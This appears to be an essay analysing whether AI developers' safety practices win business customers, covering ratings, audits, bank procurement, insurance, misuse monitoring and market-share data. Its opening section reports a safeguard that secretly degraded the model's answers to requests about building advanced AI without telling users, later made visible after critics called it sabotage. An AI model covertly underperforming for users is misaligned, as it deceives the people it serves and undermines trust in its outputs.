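Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If a request set off the model's safeguards for biology or cybersecurity, an older model answered and the user received a notice. Users received no notice from another safeguard, which applied to requests for help with building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic included it because it did not want to speed up developers whose precautions might be weaker than its own.

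The current system card no longer contains the original description of this safeguard, but Willison (2026) reproduced it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic had written that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". It would make Claude's answers less effective, for instance by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

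Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers began to object within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. About a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

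According to the system card's list of changes, dated 11 June, Anthropic replaced the hidden version. It kept the restriction itself, but in Claude's apps it now has an older model answer the request and tells the user. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason. The new version took more than a day to reach everyone.

The critics knew about this safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Customers did not find it by using Fable 5, and most probably never could have, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one. A less open developer might have kept the same safeguard and avoided the criticism, so developers have a reason to disclose less if disclosure mainly brings trouble.

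Making the safeguard visible also had a drawback. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more mistaken refusals after the change.

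### Can outsiders make more of it visible?

The obvious objection to the essay is that customers don't have to inspect everything themselves, because somebody else can do it and publish the results. How much this helps depends on what the inspectors can see, who pays them and whether buyers take notice.

Ratings are the easiest part for customers to find. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers criticised companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, clear decision-makers and independent audits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that the best grade was a C+ and that the index draws on public data and information from the companies. With these sources, reviewers can tell much more easily when a company has not made a promise than when it has broken one.

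SaferAI's study has the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and scored whether it contained a commitment, without judging whether the commitment was any good. They noted that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, despite having promised to share the results. They also warned that ratings might encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

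A buyer who consults more than one rating may get contradictory answers. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two ratings measure different things, since SaferAI looks only at written commitments, but a buyer would need to read the methods closely to know that.

Donations fund the Future of Life Institute, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it grades. But it campaigns on AI policy, so some buyers may discount its grades. SaferAI disclosed a more specific conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, the company that came third in its study.

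There seems to be no public case of a customer choosing a developer because of either rating. Stelling and colleagues thought companies building products on AI models could use such assessments to judge the risks they were taking on. But the research they cite suggests developers respond to ratings mostly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A rating might therefore help a careful developer even if it doesn't affect sales.

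Outside evaluators can see more than raters because they test models before release or read internal evidence. The nonprofit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5. METR's donors and British taxpayers pay for most of this work, so the evaluators have some independence from the developer, but they still rely on it for access.

Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR doubted that the kind of survey Anthropic had used gives well-calibrated answers, and thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Few customers could have made these criticisms themselves.

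Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers outside review of such reports, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an earlier revision let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust demand a review and approve the reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so management has less freedom to pick a friendly reviewer.

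In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Evaluators who work there every day could see decisions that never appear in a report, such as a manager's choice to shorten a test. Customers would benefit only if the evaluators could publish what they found. None of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study, which predates these promises, contained a commitment to let outsiders publish their findings without interference. No buyer is yet known to have relied on an embedded evaluator's findings.

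Laws can make disclosure compulsory. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. What counts as a violation remains unclear. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the fines may discourage developers from making the detailed promises that would be most useful to a buyer.

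Illinois and California have both taken up audit laws, which aim to have an inspector check what developers do. How much an audit can show depends on the auditor's task. In an earlier policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised to run, but not that the tests would catch a dangerous model. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for audits of their accounts, the auditor also has a reason not to examine the developer too closely.

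No customer is publicly known to have chosen an AI developer because of such an audit either. But audits would fit easily into the way companies buy software, because a purchasing department could ask for one just as it asks for a security certificate. The department would learn only that the developer had passed, and a developer that did far more than the law required would get the same pass as one that barely complied.

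## How do large and regulated buyers turn trust into contracts?

The purchasing department that asks a developer for an audit report is usually only one of several departments that have to approve the purchase, and each asks for its own evidence. Take an invented example. A US bank with $200 billion in assets and a licensed subsidiary in Frankfurt wants an AI model to summarise loan applications for its lending officers. The purchase might go like this:

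| Step | What the bank asks for | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Business request | Results of a trial, and the price | Reliability |
| Vendor questionnaire | Ownership, finances, subcontractors, past incidents, certificates | Security and compliance |
| Security and privacy review | Where data goes, who can read it, how long the developer keeps it | Security and compliance |
| Model-risk validation | Accuracy on old applications that staff have already checked | Reliability |
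| Contract terms | Service levels, audit rights, notice of incidents and model changes | Reliability, security and compliance |
| Approved-supplier list | Sign-off from each reviewer, and a list of permitted uses | Compliance |
| Monitoring | Error rates, outages, incident reports | Reliability and security |
| Renewal | The year's record, fresh certificates, rivals' prices | Reliability and compliance |

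Real banks vary the order and run some of these steps at the same time.

Catastrophic risk is missing from the last column. A bank could easily add a question about it, such as whether outsiders have tested the model's ability to help make biological weapons, and some banks may do so. But the reviewers' job is to prevent losses to the bank, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

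Buyers also judge capability before they judge trustworthiness. The request to buy a model often starts with staff who have tried it and like it. Anthropic counts on this. It writes in its prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that people who try Claude "become advocates within their organizations". By the time a bank's security team first hears a developer's name, the bank may already have dropped every developer whose model did worse in the trial, however careful they were. A reputation for care therefore mostly helps a developer close a sale that its model's capability has already made likely.

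### Testing a model that the guidance leaves out

In model-risk validation, bank staff who did not build or choose a model assess whether it works. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors revised their advice on this in April 2026. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

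Validation has three parts. Staff first examine whether the model's design suits its purpose. They then compare its outputs with what actually happened. After the bank starts using the model, they keep checking that it works as products, customers and markets change. The validators need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. When the model comes from a vendor, the agencies accept that the bank may never see the code or the training data, but they expect the bank to learn how the vendor designed the model and to test its performance.

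The bank in the example might run the AI model on 600 old loan applications. If staff found no serious mistakes in the summaries, they could use the 3/n rule to estimate that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.5%. Judging the design would be much harder, because even the developer can't fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer.

However, the guidance does not cover this purchase. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. They expect a bank to use its general risk practices to decide how to control such tools. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers, but supervisors can still act against a bank that handles models unsafely or illegally.

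This may change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Until the agencies write something more specific, each bank has to devise its own test, so a careful developer has no official examination that it could pass once and show to every bank.

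### Rules that decide who may sell

The Frankfurt subsidiary has firmer rules to follow. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial companies to keep a register of their technology contracts and to consider whether they would depend too heavily on a single supplier before they sign a contract for an important function. If the AI model supports a critical or important function, the contract must set measurable service levels, let the bank inspect and audit the supplier, and provide for a transition period if the bank leaves. Most of these duties fall on the bank, which passes them on to the developer through the contract. A developer that has already drafted suitable terms can probably sign months before one that hasn't.

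HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, requires a hospital to have a developer sign a *business associate agreement* before the developer processes patient records for it. The developer promises to protect the records, use them only as the contract allows, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, the developer must return or destroy the records if that is feasible.

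US federal agencies buy cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP, which checks each service against security requirements that are stricter where a breach could do more harm. Agencies can reuse a completed assessment, so a developer's approval with one agency makes the next sale easier. This is a small case of increasing returns within procurement. But FedRAMP rewards security, and a developer that skimped on testing for dangerous behaviour could benefit just as much.

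The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most powerful models. Those that sign agree to assess and reduce risks such as a model helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, or humans losing control of an AI system. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps developers meet duties that are mandatory under the EU's AI Act. A signatory sends its detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office and need not publish them in full. The bank can find out whether a developer has signed, but it will learn much less about how well the developer is managing the risks.

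### What the voluntary certificates cover

Where the law sets no requirement, buyers rely on certificates. The most common request in the United States is for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its systems and data. A Type 1 report describes the company's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

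ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic holds a certificate and describes such certificates as independent validation of its risk frameworks. The auditors check that the organisation has policies, makes named people responsible, assesses its risks and corrects problems. They do not limit how dangerous a model may be, so two developers who accept very different levels of risk could both hold the certificate.

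AIUC-1 is a 2025 standard for AI agents (software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks). The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines an audit with technical tests. The standard covers reliability, data protection, and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons, so it addresses catastrophic risk more than SOC 2 does. But the certificate applies to a finished product, such as a customer-service agent. A buyer can learn little from it about what the developer of the underlying model does in training or how well it guards the model's files.

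### A pass mark and a graded score

Nearly all these requirements are pass-or-fail. Suppose three developers score 60, 72 and 95 out of 100 for safety, and a bank requires 70. The bank rejects the first developer and treats the other two as equal on safety. The developer that scored 95 has paid for 25 points of safety that won't help it win this contract.

When several developers have passed its checks, a bank will choose among them on capability and price, where a careful developer may be behind. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

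With a graded score, extra safety can make up for this. Say the developer with 95 for safety gets 80 for capability and price together, while the one with 72 gets 85. The result then depends on how much weight the bank gives to safety:

| Weight on safety | Careful developer | Rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark only | 80 | 85 | Rival |
| 10% | 81.5 | 83.7 | Rival |
| 20% | 83.0 | 82.4 | Careful developer |

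The careful developer wins only if safety counts for more than about 18% of the total score. Adding a few points for safety to the scoring sheet may therefore never change which developer a buyer chooses.

Buyers still have good reasons to prefer pass-or-fail standards to scores. A reviewer can quickly check that a certificate exists and defend the decision later if something goes wrong. Judging what the difference between a 72 and a 95 means requires expertise that most purchasing departments lack, and published ratings of developers disagree with one another.

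A careful developer can still gain from a pass mark by reaching it first. If it qualifies in March and its rival in September, it has six months to sign up customers who might otherwise have chosen the rival. It also gains whenever buyers raise the mark. If the mark rose to 80, the developer with 72 would have to spend money or time to catch up. Because no developer knows exactly how strict an assessor will be, most will probably aim a little above the mark. But all three effects fade once rivals have qualified, so a careful developer needs some way to keep the customers it has already won.

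### What keeps an approved supplier in place

The *switching cost* is what a customer must spend or risk to change suppliers. The bank has connected the AI model to its loan software, trained its lending officers to use it and written instructions that suit how this model responds. A different developer would have to go through the security review and validation, and the bank's lawyers would have to negotiate another contract.

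Suppose all this would cost the bank $2 million, and it pays the developer $5 million a year. A rival that was 10% cheaper would save it $500,000 a year, so the bank would need four years to recover the cost of switching. This could reduce the revenue the developer loses by being cautious. If the developer held back a new model for four months of extra testing, and the rival's better model was worth an extra $500,000 a year to the bank, the bank would lose only about $167,000 by waiting. That is far less than the cost of switching, so the bank would have no reason to leave over the delay.

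But switching costs protect a careless developer equally well. In Klein and Leffler's and Shapiro's models of reputation, sellers behave well because buyers leave as soon as they discover bad conduct. If leaving costs $2 million, the bank will tolerate any lapse it expects to cost less. Switching costs therefore help a careful developer keep the customers its reputation brought in, but they also weaken the threat of losing customers, which is what makes reputation work.

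They may also be lower than the example suggests, because AI models are replaced so quickly. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old. A bank that wants the newest model has to validate it even if it stays with the same developer. Staying saves the bank a new security review and contract, but testing a rival's model at the same time would add fairly little work.

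Customers can also avoid dependence on one developer by *multi-homing*, which means buying from several at once. This can limit disruption when a developer's models become unavailable. To comply with an order to block foreign nationals, Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone in the summer of 2026. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, said in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that teams which had planned for losing any model or vendor "barely noticed".

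Many companies have not planned for this. ITPro also reports a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, in which 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day. This suggests that switching costs are still high for about half of these companies, but their dependence also gives them a strong reason to find a second supplier. DORA pushes European banks the same way by requiring them to plan how they would leave a supplier they depend on.

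Once a bank has approved two developers, the $2 million is no longer much of an obstacle. The bank can send each task to whichever model does it better or more cheaply. A reputation for care may therefore get a developer approved without getting it most of the bank's work.

### Buying through a cloud company

Many customers never sign a contract with the developer. ITPro reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud partners. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon or Google can buy Claude from the same company, often under a contract its lawyers have approved. This gets a new developer through much of procurement quickly, but it does the same for every other developer whose models the cloud company sells, so the bank can also switch between them more easily.

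Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so they gain when Claude sells well. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its major cloud providers also have competing models and could favour them on price, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A bank that has come to trust its cloud provider over years could then end up buying whichever model the provider prefers.

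Selling through partners can also weaken precautions. In another warning reported by NDTV Profit, Anthropic said its customer identity checks vary by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep out people who want to misuse its models. A developer that required stricter checks on every channel might lose some sales through its partners.

Some ways of keeping customers don't depend on trust. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic might use the money from its share sale to buy companies in which it could embed Claude and block other models. Claude would then gain customers who had never compared developers, and their spending would appear in the same sales figures as spending by customers who chose Claude because they trusted Anthropic.

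### Could insurance put a price on safety?

Insurers might turn differences in safety into differences in price, which purchasing departments find hard to do. If a company paid less to insure its use of a careful developer's model, the size of the saving would indicate how much safer the insurer judged that model to be. The company would not need to understand the developer's precautions, because the insurer would have studied them.

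Many insurers have first responded by excluding AI instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some kinds of professional and management liability. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Such an exclusion is cruder than a pass mark because it treats every developer's customers alike.

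Specialist policies are more promising. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, tests AI products and arranges insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from products that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to its AIUC-1 audits. All three have a reason to find out which products fail, because they or their partners pay the claims.

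But insurers mostly assess a product in a particular use. A model that is cheap to insure for drafting marketing emails may be expensive to insure for medical advice, so the choice of developer may matter less than the task. Insurers also rarely publish what they charge for specialist cover, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they charge less for one developer's models than for another's. Even a generous discount might be small compared with what a buyer spends on AI. If the bank paid $100,000 a year for cover, a 20% discount would save it $20,000, or 0.4% of its $5 million AI bill.

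Insurance would do even less to reward precautions against catastrophe. Suppose a developer's precautions reduce the yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 billion from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The expected saving to the world is $90 million a year. If the bank's policy pays out at most $25 million, the insurer's expected saving is at most $22,500 a year. The insurer would save anything only if the bank were liable for the disaster, which is unlikely.

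Adding more customers does not solve this. With 1,000 such policies, the insurer's expected saving would rise to $22.5 million, but one disaster could bring claims of $25 billion on a single day. Insurers stay in business by covering losses that mostly happen at different times. They have good reason to exclude a disaster that would hit all their customers at once, and if they do, premiums will no longer depend on the risk of it.

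### A precaution that made the product harder to buy

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep prompts and responses for 30 days when customers used its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. It deletes the data after that unless its automated systems have flagged something or the law requires it to keep the data longer. Many business customers had been used to *zero data retention*, under which the developer stores nothing.

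Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company wanted the data. Someone planning a serious cyberattack can divide the work into many tasks and spread them over different sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and then immediately discards it may detect nothing suspicious, so the developer has to store the exchanges and compare them to find the pattern. The comparison can also reveal that someone is using a customer's stolen password.

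Customers in regulated industries often understood the reason for this but found the models difficult to use on these terms. A company that lets another supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them. It must also follow its internal rules on storing and auditing the data. Human review of suspicious cases was also a problem for Anthropic, because rules tightly limit who may see some kinds of information, such as privileged legal material and drug safety reports, and many customers wanted only their own staff to look.

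In the invented bank, then, the new precaution could go unnoticed in the business request but fail the privacy review. Because this measure against misuse created a compliance problem, reviewers who were doing their job properly had a reason to prefer a developer that monitored misuse less closely.

Anthropic had acknowledged that its data retention policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to a report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI offered zero data retention on its most capable models to eligible business customers. OpenAI also announced Private Safety Processing, which Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes as a way to monitor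 for misuse without keeping prompts and outputs.

At the start of September, Anthropic backed down. It said it was building a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and that eligible customers could have zero data retention on its Fable models until the replacement was ready. Judging by Anthropic's stated reasons for needing stored data, it was giving up an effective way to detect the most sophisticated misuse through those customers' accounts.

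It is hard to say how much business the policy had cost. Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus, and thezvi lists it among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, in which revenue grew by 45%, down from 145% in the quarter before. He also mentions that people disliked several of Anthropic's other models and that OpenAI's new one was impressive. Any of these could explain most of the slowdown.

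An early version of the replacement came out on 23 November. Customers using the most powerful models still have to keep 30 days of data, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. According to Metz, Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds something, the customer gets an alert with the details and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't read the data.

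Anthropic designed this system with more than 100 customers, and says that its discussions included every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. It doesn't charge for the system, although customers pay their cloud provider for storage. The customers it quotes are enthusiastic, but the quotes appear on its own website. Still, customers' involvement in the design is good evidence that some large buyers will put work into making a precaution usable rather than go elsewhere. A bank that has set up the storage, the keys and a team to handle the alerts also has more to rebuild if it changes developer.

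The new arrangement protects some people better than others. When a criminal steals a bank's password, the bank wants to know and will probably act on the alert. If a customer is itself misusing the model, the details go to that customer and Anthropic gets only a bare warning. An attack spread over several companies' accounts may also be harder to recognise when each company holds only its own part of the evidence. Anthropic reduced the commercial cost of its precaution by giving customers control over the data, as their reviewers had asked, but no reviewer represented the people who might be harmed by a customer's misuse.

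## Do sales figures show customers choosing AI developers for safety?

Anthropic usually ranks first when outsiders rate AI developers' safety, and by some measures it now sells more AI to businesses than any rival. But its models are also very good at writing software, the use of AI that businesses spend most on, so its sales might be much the same even if no customer cared about safety.

### How much each developer sells to businesses

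Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, publishes the most widely quoted estimates. For its report *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US business decision-makers between 8 and 26 September (岳, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, 2026). Menlo combined their answers with company accounts and outside data (*Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза*, 2026), so its figures are estimates and not a count of sales.

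Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to AI developers' models through an API, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Google's API sales probably still grew. Menlo estimates that total business spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold, and if API spending grew as fast, Google's 9% share is worth more than twice what its 21% share was worth a year earlier.

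The Ramp AI Index uses payments instead of interviews. Ramp, which provides company cards and bill-payment software, counts the share of its business customers that paid each developer in a given month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026, but gives no figure for Google. In May 2025, the shares were 12.9% for Anthropic and 38.7% for OpenAI, according to *A semmiből jött, de totálisan felforgatta az AI-piacot* (Világgazdaság, 2026).

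A company that pays Anthropic hasn't necessarily chosen it over OpenAI. In October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is at least 63.8% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp.

OpenAI did better in a survey of very large companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, reported the answers of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and they did not pick the executives at random. Of the companies, 78% regularly used OpenAI's models and 44% regularly used Anthropic's. The executives expected 53% of their companies' spending on models in 2026 to go to OpenAI, and 18% each to Anthropic and Google, according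 to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

OpenAI also led in two other surveys. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* reports a March 2026 survey by Enterprise Technology Research of about 500 respondents. For *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) asked companies in August which platform they mainly used to run AI agents, and 162 named one.

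| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Businesses paying | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |
| The Decoder, on a16z's survey, January 2026 | Expected share of model spending in 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| SaaStr, March 2026 | Companies using it and planning to continue | 48% | 56% | 40% |
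| Marshall, August 2026 | Main platform for agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |

The two investors, one in Anthropic and one in OpenAI, each report that the company they backed is ahead. This may reflect bias, but their surveys were also about eight months apart and covered different kinds of company. Ramp's index leaves out large companies that use other payment systems. Marshall's respondents volunteered, and a disproportionate share came from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

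The sources agree much more closely about the direction of change. Figures from Menlo, Ramp and Enterprise Technology Research show that Anthropic grew very quickly in 2025 and the first half of 2026, and a16z found that it had gained more ground than any other leading developer.

### What buyers say they want

The survey result most favourable to safety comes from Menlo's 2024 report, quoted in Willison (2024). Of the companies that moved to a new model, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. These figures add up to 173%, so companies could give more than one reason, and we can't tell which was decisive. The survey also combined security and safety in a single answer, and most of the companies that gave it were probably thinking of data security.

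Menlo has since emphasised performance. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Menlo had concluded from a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders that performance determines which vendor companies choose. In its 2026 report, Menlo wrote that "money follows capability". The executives in a16z's survey likewise said they used Anthropic for software and data analysis because its models had improved rapidly. Price may also be becoming more important. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23% of companies named the price of processing text as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% a month earlier.

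Morning Consult instead studied what buyers associate with each supplier. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, Pink compares eight brands on 18 needs that might lead a company to buy AI. In this kind of study, a score above zero means buyers associate a brand with a need more often than would be expected from how well known the brand is.

| Need | Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
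| Governance that stands up to an audit | Business managers | +6 | About −4 to −6 | About −5 to −6 |
| Reliability good enough for large companies | Business managers | +3 | −1 | −5 |
| Trustworthy AI | Business managers | −1 | Not given | Not given |
| Measurable value | Business managers | −7 | Not given | Not given |

So Anthropic seems to have a distinctive reputation for good governance among buyers who know it. But its score for trustworthy AI, which Pink calls the most important need in the market, was only −1 among business managers and +1 among IT managers. Buyers apparently see governance as narrower than trust. For example, a compliance department can find an audit trail useful even if nobody there has thought about catastrophic risk.

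Pink gives no date or sample size for the study, and at the time about half of buyers had never used Anthropic's products. Google and OpenAI were much better known despite their poor scores for governance. The study also can't show whether companies thought well of Anthropic's governance before they bought Claude or only afterwards.

A *choice experiment* is more informative than asking people whether safety matters, because it makes them give something up to get it. Researchers show buyers pairs of imaginary products that differ in price, accuracy and other features, such as whether outside experts have approved the developer's precautions. Suppose 60% choose the approved product when everything else is equal, and the choices divide evenly once it costs 8% more. The typical buyer then values the approval at about 8% of the price. By varying the type of approval, researchers could measure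 separately how much buyers value data security and catastrophic-risk precautions, which surveys tend to lump together.

Even then, the buyers aren't spending real money, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do. A manager answering alone also doesn't have to justify an 8% higher price to a finance department. An experiment like this is therefore better for learning which kinds of safety buyers value most than for predicting how much revenue a careful developer would gain.

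### Trust or better code?

A developer that leads in the largest category of AI spending will have a large share of the whole market, whatever buyers think of its character. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. PitchBook, a financial research company, reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, held 54% of business coding (PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026)). Enterprise Technology Research attributed much of Claude's growth to coding assistants.

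Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic wins 65% of spending on coding and 30% of spending on everything else. If coding makes up 72% of the market, Anthropic's total share is about 55%, the same as in Menlo's estimate. The quality of its models might explain all of that share. Or quality alone could explain 55% of coding and 20% of the rest, with trust adding ten points to each. Both explanations predict the same market shares, so more precise sales figures would not show which is right. Economists call this an identification problem.

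The timing of sales gives a little evidence about why customers choose a developer. Anthropic has presented itself as a safety-focused company from the beginning, but its sales have risen in bursts. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of the business market doubled from 12% to 24% in 2024, as some companies moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) puts the share at 32% by the middle of 2025. A slowly changing reputation for safety can't by itself explain such sudden growth.

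Reputation could still have made each burst larger. A hospital might have preferred Anthropic for years but refused to use a weaker model. When Claude caught up, the hospital would have switched at once, and an outsider would have seen only a customer choosing the best model. If customers mainly use trust to choose between models of similar quality, its effect will always appear at the same time as an improvement in capability.

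Google's decline fits the capability explanation better. Wang and colleagues found that Google was strong across many uses but clearly weaker in coding. As companies spent more on coding, Google's share would have fallen even if buyers trusted it as much as before.

If customers chose Anthropic mainly because they trusted it, it should also do fairly well among companies that buy AI for other purposes. In Marshall's August survey, which leaned towards companies outside technology, it came far behind OpenAI and Google as a main platform for agents. This is only weak evidence against the trust explanation, because the survey covered one kind of product and the leading platform had changed several times since April as the sample changed. Anthropic also attracted unusual interest from possible future customers, with 36 companies considering its platform compared with 45 already using it.

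### What retention can and cannot reveal

In its prospectus, Anthropic says only that its position on safety may attract businesses. Companies word prospectuses cautiously because investors can sue them over false claims, so "may" doesn't mean that Anthropic thinks the effect is small. But the statement gives no estimate of the effect.

*Net revenue retention* is the sales figure that sounds most like loyalty. It compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. Anthropic reported about 900% as of 30 September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, customers who spent $1 million a year earlier would now be spending $9 million.

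Loyal customers could produce net revenue retention of 900%, but the figure could be just as high after many customers had left. This would happen if customers responsible for half of last year's revenue had gone and the rest were spending 18 times as much. The number of customers who stay is a separate figure and is more useful for judging trust.

Much of the increase also came from growth in the whole market. According to Menlo's figures, the average company that uses AI spends almost five times as much on it as a year ago, partly because AI agents keep working without a person typing each request. A developer that kept the same share of each customer's AI budget would therefore have had a retention figure of nearly 500%. Anthropic's was about 1.8 times that, so its existing customers seem to have moved a larger share of their AI budgets to Claude, although Menlo's sample and Anthropic's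 customers are different groups. Anthropic's customers might have trusted it more after a year of using Claude, or Claude might have become better at coding.

Existing customers seem to account for most of Anthropic's growth. Its revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times that of the year before. If the retention figure covers the same period, customers from a year earlier contributed around nine-thirteenths, or 70%, of the latest year's revenue. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900, but some of these are existing customers who used to spend less. Customers will stay and spend more with any supplier whose product becomes more useful, so this growth doesn't show that they chose Anthropic for safety.

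Switching costs are another explanation. PitchBook's analysts think Claude Code is so deeply embedded in companies' software and compliance systems that switching costs will outlast any lead in capability tests. Changing models can be laborious. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported that 47% of surveyed companies had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous year. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found it almost effortless.

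### Why new models bring in most of the revenue

According to the prospectus, 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. A company that replaced Claude Opus 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 would have contributed to that 80% while staying with the same supplier. New customers that had never used an older model would also have contributed, and Anthropic gained many of those. The figure therefore doesn't prove that AI customers have no loyalty, though people sometimes take it that way.

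Data from Vercel, a platform through which software developers reach many companies' models, raises the same difficulty. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*, use of a typical model there peaks within four weeks of its launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. TechRadar describes the users as showing no loyalty. Yet the most widely used paid models on its list, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.5, all come from Anthropic, so customers who switch models quickly may still be loyal to the company that makes them.

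The 80% figure suggests that customers won't keep paying for an old model out of loyalty. A trusted developer has to keep releasing better models, and its reputation may only give it the first chance to sell them.

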